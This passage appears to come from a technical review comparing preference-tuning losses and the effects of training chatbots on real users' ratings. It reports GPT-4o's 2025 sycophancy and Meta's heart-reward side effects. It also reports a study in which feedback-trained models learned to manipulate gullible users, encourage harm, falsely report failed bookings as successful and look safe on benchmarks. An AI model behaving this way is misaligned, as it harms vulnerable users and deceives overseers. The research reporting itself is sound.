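An already tuned model leaves less room for any loss to improve it. When Chen and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the models trained with the seven losses all averaged between 43.7 and 45.5. Even a model labeled "base" may have had such tuning. The public Qwen3-4B base checkpoint scored 5.95 on MT-Bench before Afanasyev and Iov trained it. SFT lowered the score to 5.40, and DPO lowered it further to 5.30. A comparison that starts from such a model partly measures which loss lowers scores the least.

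Another problem is that these comparisons train KTO on preference pairs split into separate good and bad examples. KTO then has less information than DPO, so a narrow loss to DPO is a respectable result, but its labels are also more evenly balanced than real ratings would be. The tests therefore measure how much KTO loses when pairs are available, but they can't measure how well it does without pairs, which is when there is most reason to use it.

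### Better data or a better loss?

Karouzos and colleagues varied the data and the method separately. They aimed to produce good summaries of news articles without using human preferences about such summaries. In one condition, both stages of training used Reddit data. In the other, a larger teacher model wrote summaries of news articles, and the researchers labelled the teacher's summary as preferred and the original one as rejected. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's win rates against human-written summaries.

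| Method | Reddit data, tested on Reddit | Reddit data, tested on news | Teacher's news data, tested on news |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 59.6% | 36.1% | 83.4% |
| DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 78.5% |
| KTO | 81.1% | 51.1% | 83.0% |
| GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 80.2% |

Switching to the teacher's data raised the news win rate by 20 to 47 points. With that data, the four methods scored within five points of one another, and plain SFT on the teacher's summaries did best. The choice of method mattered more with the Reddit data, where all three preference-tuning methods had news win rates at least 15 points higher than SFT's.

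To check whether some of the gain came from the teacher's skill regardless of subject, the researchers also had it summarize Reddit posts. DPO on these summaries reached a 62.9% win rate on news, 4.8 points above DPO on the original Reddit data. Using the teacher's news summaries instead added another 15.6 points, so relevant examples mattered more than a better writer. A tenth of the news data worked about as well as all of it, and KTO's win rate rose slightly, to 84.4%.

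About 10% of the resulting summaries began "The article discusses" and went on to what the author "argues" or "describes", compared with about 0.2% of human summaries. The win rates don't account for this repetitiveness because the judge saw one summary at a time.

The choice of prompts also affects results. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) keeps DPO fixed and trains on different subsets of the prompts. Training on the prompts where the model's preferences between responses varied most gave better results than training on random ones, across several models and datasets and at more than one value of β. This agrees with the data-selection study in which discarding a third of the pairs raised SLiC's performance above that of DPO trained on all of them.

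Comparisons between datasets have the same tuning problem as comparisons between losses. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compares preference datasets by running DPO on each with the same settings for a given model. If the best settings for one dataset can be the worst for another, some of the apparent difference in quality may come from how well the settings suit each dataset. Karouzos and colleagues' gains are too large to dismiss as an effect of tuning, but a gap of a few points between two datasets could easily come from it.

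Li estimates that the choice of loss changes GSM8K scores by about 1 point, compared with about 9 for online versus offline training and 50 for model size. The first figure looks too low, because it matches early runs in which a software bug gave every seed the same data order. After the bug was fixed, DPO, IPO and KTO differed by 3.2 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 3.6 points at 7 billion. On harder competition mathematics, the best and worst methods differed by only half a point.

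### Online and offline training

The 9-point figure comes from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the online method SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points on GSM8K. At 0.5 billion parameters, SGRPO scored 1.5 points below DPO and used 46 times as much compute as the best offline methods. Li suggests that the smaller model solved too few problems to learn from its own correct answers. On competition mathematics, SGRPO beat DPO by less than 0.1 points.

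SGRPO also had no KL penalty, so online sampling was not the only difference. Two other online losses scored 39.6% and 5.2%, much worse than DPO at the same size. So the choice of loss mattered far more within online training than in Li's overall estimate.

Karouzos and colleagues argue that offline methods specialise too much in their training data. When trained on Reddit data, DPO and GRPO had similar win rates on news, at 58.1% and 58.8%. DPO's win rate fell 31.8 points from Reddit to news, while GRPO's fell only 3.8, but DPO's larger drop came almost entirely from doing much better on Reddit. Anyone who needed both kinds of summary would therefore still have been better off with DPO.

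PPO reached 59.7% on news but only 44.3% on Reddit, the task it was trained on, where the SFT model it started from reached 59.6%. A drop that large suggests the run was badly tuned. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites two 2024 studies for the view that PPO can match or beat DPO on hard tasks if it is carefully tuned and uses samples from the current policy.

Online training had a clearer advantage in variety. The researchers generated 16 summaries of each article and measured how much their meanings differed, on a scale where zero means no difference. With the teacher's data, the offline methods scored 0.07 to 0.08, PPO 0.22 and GRPO 0.25. The online models learned from their own summaries, which a reward model scored, so they copied less of the teacher's style.

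Some of the benefit of online training may come from using the model's own responses. In the earlier dialogue tests of the hinge and logistic losses, switching to the SFT model's own samples produced a large gain even though training remained offline.

### What open pipelines use

DPO is still the usual pairwise method in open post-training recipes. Mahadik and colleagues (October 2026) cite Zephyr (2023), Tülu 2 (2023) and Tülu 3 (2024) as recipes that tuned DPO's settings for particular models and data. Their main experiments use Dolci-Instruct-DPO, a preference dataset the Olmo team released in 2025. Lambert's list of DPO models from 2025 also supports this view of DPO's place in open recipes.

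Some of these pipelines use a modified DPO. Following the Tülu 3 team's recommendation, *When Data is the Algorithm* divides each response's log-ratio by its length. It sets β to 5 for seven of its eight models, compared with the usual 0.1. Because of the division, a β of 5 is equivalent to 0.1 in standard DPO for a 50-token response and 0.01 for a 500-token response. Mahadik and colleagues also found 0.01 best at every model size on the Dolci data, although it was the lowest value they tried.

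KTO and listwise losses are not the main method in any of these recipes. KTO is mostly an option in libraries such as TRL and a baseline in research. Based on the OLMo result, Karouzos and colleagues recommend it for safety-critical tasks when no synthetic data are available for the target domain. Its limited use probably has as much to do with data as with quality. A team that generates several responses to each prompt and scores them with a model can make as many pairs as it wants, so it gains little from a method that doesn't need pairs.

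## What happens when models are trained on real users' thumbs

Companies that run popular chatbots have the most to gain from binary feedback, because their users label responses for free. But the main tests of KTO, BCO and DRO didn't use clicks from a live product. The evidence on real clicks comes mostly from the companies, which usually used them to train a reward model for reinforcement learning. Their results are therefore better evidence about the feedback than about any particular loss.

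### How often people click

Most people never rate a response. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) reports that 372 developers at Google sent an internal coding assistant about 36,000 messages over nine weeks in 2025 and rated about 200 of its answers, or 0.6%. Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a response to give it a heart, and about 0.1% of responses get one, according to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 1% to 3% of users are willing to give explicit feedback.

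Binary labels are therefore plentiful only for a very large service. Meta trained on 100,000 responses with hearts. At a rate of 0.1%, collecting that many takes about 100 million responses. Collecting 100,000 ratings at the Google assistant's rate would take about 17 million messages. A company with a few thousand users might get labels faster by paying annotators.

Thumbs-up can greatly outnumber thumbs-down. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) sampled 563,612 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude, and 79.8% of the ratings were positive. The monthly positive share rose from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later. At the overall 79.8%, KTO's recommended weights would count each bad example three to four times as much as a good one.

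Written reactions, by contrast, are more often negative than positive. About 7% of the Google developers' messages expressed a negative sentiment and 1% a positive one. In WildFeedback, a dataset of ChatGPT conversations labelled by GPT-4, users express dissatisfaction in 12% of conversations and satisfaction in 5%. This is probably because users have to write a correction to get a better answer but don't need to reply to a good one.

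The users who click are also not a random sample of readers. Sharma and colleagues warn that users may rate mainly the responses they find notably good or bad. Suppose 900 of 1,000 readers like a response and 1% of those 900 click thumbs-up, while 9% of the 100 who dislike it click thumbs-down. The response gets nine of each, although 90% of its readers liked it. No loss function can correct this bias without an estimate of who doesn't click.

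Meta's heart data has a related problem because it includes no explicit negative label. Responses without a heart counted as negative examples, even though most users who liked a response never reacted to it. The trained model therefore predicts whether a response will attract a heart, which is only loosely related to whether it satisfies people.

### What a click measures

A user who gives a thumbs-up to one of the beach-date tips might be responding to the advice, its friendly tone, or the fact that the date went well. The user can't tell how a different tip would have worked out. Ratings of technical answers have the same problem. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer may be frustrated by a correct answer they don't understand, or satisfied with a plausible one that contains a subtle error.

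Ratings also vary with features that have little to do with accuracy. *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (2025) found in an AI health coach's logs that responses arriving within 10 seconds had an average rating of 4.25, compared with 3.98 for those that took more than 30. Highly rated messages averaged 2,123 characters and low-rated ones 1,275. These correlations are weak, and harder questions may take longer to answer.

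Praise can reward a model for doing what it shouldn't. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied written feedback in two public chat logs, WildChat and LMSYS. In both, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random prompts. The researchers read these prompts and found users praising the model for answering inappropriate requests and, in LMSYS, encouraging it to continue after a successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets around the model's safety training). In WildChat, however, the prompts that led to praise were also the best written, so praise often reflected good work.

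A thumbs-down may be more reliable than a thumbs-up. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says it usually means that something went wrong. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that refusals made up less than 3% of responses and were about as common before praise as before complaints, which suggests that few complaints would penalize a model for properly refusing a request.

A single label also depends on how demanding the user is. Suppose the chance of approval is σ(quality − threshold). A response of quality 1 then gets a thumbs-up 27% of the time from a strict user with a threshold of 2, while a worse response, of quality 0, gets a thumbs-up 73% of the time from a lenient user with a threshold of −1. If each user rates only one of the responses, the worse one can easily end up with the better label.

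Differences in how strictly users rate responses average out with enough labels, unless strict and lenient users ask about different topics. BCO's reweighting corrects for differences between topics, but not between users rating responses on the same topic.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. By OpenAI's account, it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

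OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback. The company had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

In a longer, more specific account on 2 May, OpenAI said the update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the thumbs signal had probably amplified the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases.

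OpenAI called this an early assessment, and neither account includes a test with the thumbs signal removed. The episode is therefore good evidence that a model can become sycophantic after a company adds users' thumbs to its training rewards, but we can't tell from it how much of the change the thumbs caused.

Before release, the model did well in automated tests of its abilities and behaviour, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. It also did well in a trial with a small number of users. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and by users' choices between two responses, so the trial rewarded some of the same tendencies as the training. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users in the trial liked it.

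Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behaviour problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch even when user trials look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early. It kept thumbs as a training signal but planned to revise its use of feedback to favour long-term satisfaction.

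### Meta's live test

Meta published a controlled comparison, which the OpenAI accounts lack. Han and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model to predict whether a response would get a heart. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three rewards: helpfulness, safety and predicted hearts. Two versions differed from the baseline only in the weight on hearts. Each of the three models answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

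| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million responses | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 1,280 | −16% | 2.8% |

Training on hearts clearly produced more hearts. The 28% gain with the higher weight is far too large to be due to chance. The 9.7% gain is less certain, because its p-value of 0.034 is valid only if the prompts are independent, and one user may have sent many of them.

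The side effects came from how people use hearts. Users often give one at the end of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The model with the higher weight on hearts learned to say goodbye too early, sometimes in several replies in a row. Both heart-trained models also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Their tone became more cheerful, but their average response length hardly changed.

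The version that got 28% more hearts lost 16% of its helpfulness score, and safety scores fell in both versions, although the paper's introduction claims up to 28% more hearts while maintaining helpfulness and safety. The lower weight was a better compromise, but the share of responses containing "bye" still nearly tripled.

The reward model was more useful for predicting how users would react to a new model. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score on a fixed set of prompts correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts each version received from users. Meta could use the reward model to reject a version that users would like less, without training a model on its scores. The researchers advise combining it with checks on facts and safety, because its score mainly captures a positive tone. It was also poor at telling true answers from false ones.

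A new user whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on the first day also had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. A share of thumbs-up ten points higher was associated with 5% higher odds, and the same difference in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. People who already like the chatbot may both give more hearts and stay longer, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts makes people return.

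### Models that learn whom to manipulate

A few easily influenced users could have a large effect if the model can recognise them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and trained it in repeated rounds. In each round, the current model talked to users, and KTO then updated it using the best-rated conversations as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones.

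Other language models played the users. In one setting, simulated users told a therapy-style chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drugs, and approved if it encouraged them. In another, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the failure. The remaining settings involved advice about risky actions and questions about politics.

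Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft, and to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. It also left out the dangers of risky actions and agreed with extreme political views. At first, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic, so the researchers repeated the therapy test with a group in which only 2% of users could be influenced this way. The model still learned to give those users harmful encouragement while behaving normally with almost everyone else.

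This was possible because the users' descriptions included traits such as being gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The result also held when the descriptions identified gullibility less directly. KTO tends to ignore examples that conflict with the rest of the data, but this didn't protect the 2% of users, presumably because their descriptions let the model learn to treat them differently.

Mixing in human preference data about safety had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. But it improved the model's scores on standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Those tests were already a poor guide, since the trained model scored about the same as the original on sycophancy and toxicity when 2% of users could be influenced.

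The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but the model being trained could still learn from borderline cases that the filter let through. In the booking test, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. Using the removed conversations as bad examples, or scoring harm on a five-point scale, didn't reliably solve the problem.

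This 2024 experiment used small models and invented users, so it shows that models can learn such targeting, but not how often this happens. The effect doesn't seem specific to KTO, since preliminary runs that fine-tuned the model on its best-rated responses gave similar results. Harmful behaviour also emerged in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) continues this work with methods to measure and detect manipulation aimed at vulnerable people.

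The closest evidence from real users comes from the Claude study, in which Sharma and colleagues used automated classifiers to find conversations that risked distorting a person's beliefs, values or actions, for example because Claude confirmed a persecution fantasy or scripted every message to a partner. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one in a thousand ordinary conversations. For all three kinds of distortion, rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk had a higher share of thumbs-up than average.

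Users seemed to notice some harms and not others. Conversations in which they came to believe something false had above-average ratings, but those in which they acted on the model's advice and regretted it were rated well below average. The second result is partly true by definition, since the classifier looked for regret. The study can't show that people would have preferred a riskier response to a safer one, because nobody saw both.

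### Complaints, mouse movements and other implicit feedback

Implicit feedback is information that people give without being asked to rate anything, such as a complaint in their next message. Nam and colleagues detected positive or negative sentiment in about 8% of the developers' messages, 13 times the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Their automatic labels matched human judgements in 75% of a checked sample.

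Complaints are plentiful but hard to learn from. Liu, Zhang and Choi had a stronger model rewrite responses that users had complained about, using either the prompt alone or the prompt and the complaint. When a reward model was given the complaint, it favored the two versions about equally on the LMSYS data. Without the complaint, it favored the complaint-guided version only 19% of the time. Users often complain about something they hadn't specified in the prompt, and other people with the same prompt may not want the same thing. Training on the complaint-guided rewrites improved results on MT-Bench's short questions but not on WildBench's longer, more complex ones.

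DPO normally can't learn from a single labelled response, so Wang and colleagues' method, DRIFT, builds a pair from each user complaint. It treats the response that drew the complaint as rejected and a new one from the current model, generated with the complaint in its input, as preferred. After two rounds on about 11,000 complaints, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. The length-controlled win rate rose less, from 39.7% to 42.7%.

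A method called SPIN did the reverse, using responses that had satisfied users as preferred and the model's own as rejected. Its win rate fell to 20.6%. This is weaker evidence for learning from complaints than it looks, because ChatGPT had written the responses in the logs, and Qwen's own responses may often have been better. SPIN trained Qwen to prefer ChatGPT's responses, while DRIFT trained it to prefer its own, which could explain much of the difference regardless of what users had felt.

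Mouse movements can provide feedback without the user writing anything. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) recorded 59 paid workers as they asked chatbots about topics they had chosen, using a webcam to estimate where each person was looking. In 695 side-by-side comparisons, reward models that saw only the text predicted the preferred response about 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. A model that used mouse and gaze data reached 64%, mostly because people spent longer on responses they liked and read more of them.

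The 64% accuracy is probably too high, because the researchers used all the data, including the test examples, to choose which 50 measurements to keep. Accuracy was 61% with every measurement included. Mouse data helped more than gaze data, especially with long responses, where people had to move the mouse into the text box to scroll.

They then trained eight small models with a variant of DPO on the predicted preferences, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the responses out of 10. Training on predictions from mouse data and text length raised the average score by 0.35 over supervised fine-tuning, compared with 0.12 for predictions from the text alone. Training on the workers' actual choices raised it by 0.11, but with a different loss, so the comparison doesn't show that mouse movements are better than asking people. Adding gaze data improved the predictions but reduced the training gain to 0.19.

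A chatbot company could collect mouse data from far more conversations than users rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But workers had to spend at least 90 seconds on each topic and knew the website was recording them, so ordinary users may behave differently. Chang and colleagues also warn that their results might encourage companies to track people without consent.

### Would pairwise votes be safer?

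A thumbs-up or thumbs-down can depend on the user's standards and mood, the difficulty of the question, and how the conversation has gone so far. These factors cancel out when one person compares two responses to the same prompt, because both responses share them. A pairwise vote also has a clear loser, whereas an unrated response may be good or bad.

A user comparing two responses may still prefer the one that is more flattering, longer or more confidently wrong, for the same reason that they would give it a thumbs-up. OpenAI's trials included side-by-side choices, but these didn't prevent the GPT-4o release. Comparisons also reflect what people think at the moment of choosing, so they miss harms that appear later.

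Who gives the feedback may matter more than its format. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will judge its response, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. It has much more information about a user, from their messages and stored memories. Annotators are less protected from tricks tailored to them when they talk to the model themselves, as they did for Anthropic-HH, because the conversation gives the model clues about them.

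Ordinary users can also give false feedback on purpose. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that a small amount of malicious feedback was enough to make a model spread incorrect information. Paid annotators can be dishonest too, but a company can check their work and dismiss them.

Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model built to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite responses that would undermine a person's judgement, and used the preference model to choose among 32 sampled responses to each. The chosen responses were about as harmful as the average response. This is better than the thumbs data would suggest, but a standard preference model still gave little protection. The prompts were artificial and the grader was noisy, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

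### Remedies

Limiting the weight on user clicks has the best direct evidence. In Meta's test, reducing the weight from 0.3 to 0.1 kept about a third of the gain in hearts and cut the loss of helpfulness from 16% to 4%. Finding the right weight requires experiments with a measure of quality that doesn't depend on clicks. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a response is helpful enough, but they didn't test this.

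Cleaning the data has worked less well. Meta's reward model learned to give proper refusals lower scores because users rarely give them a heart. Filtering out the unsafe examples barely changed this, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward instead. The filters in the simulated experiment had similar limits.

Instead of training on clicks directly, a company can use them to find conversations that went wrong and have experts write or choose better responses, which become ordinary training examples or preference pairs. Nam and colleagues propose using sentiment in developers' messages in this way. The expert's judgement then decides what the model learns, so a flattering response isn't rewarded just because the user liked it. However, each example again requires paid work.

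Longer-term signals might help correct for clicks' focus on immediate reactions, as OpenAI hoped, but Han and colleagues found that outcomes such as retention can be much harder to predict from individual responses. Retention also doesn't always mean that users benefit. The Claude study found people who returned compulsively for help with everyday decisions, and a retention target would count them as successes.
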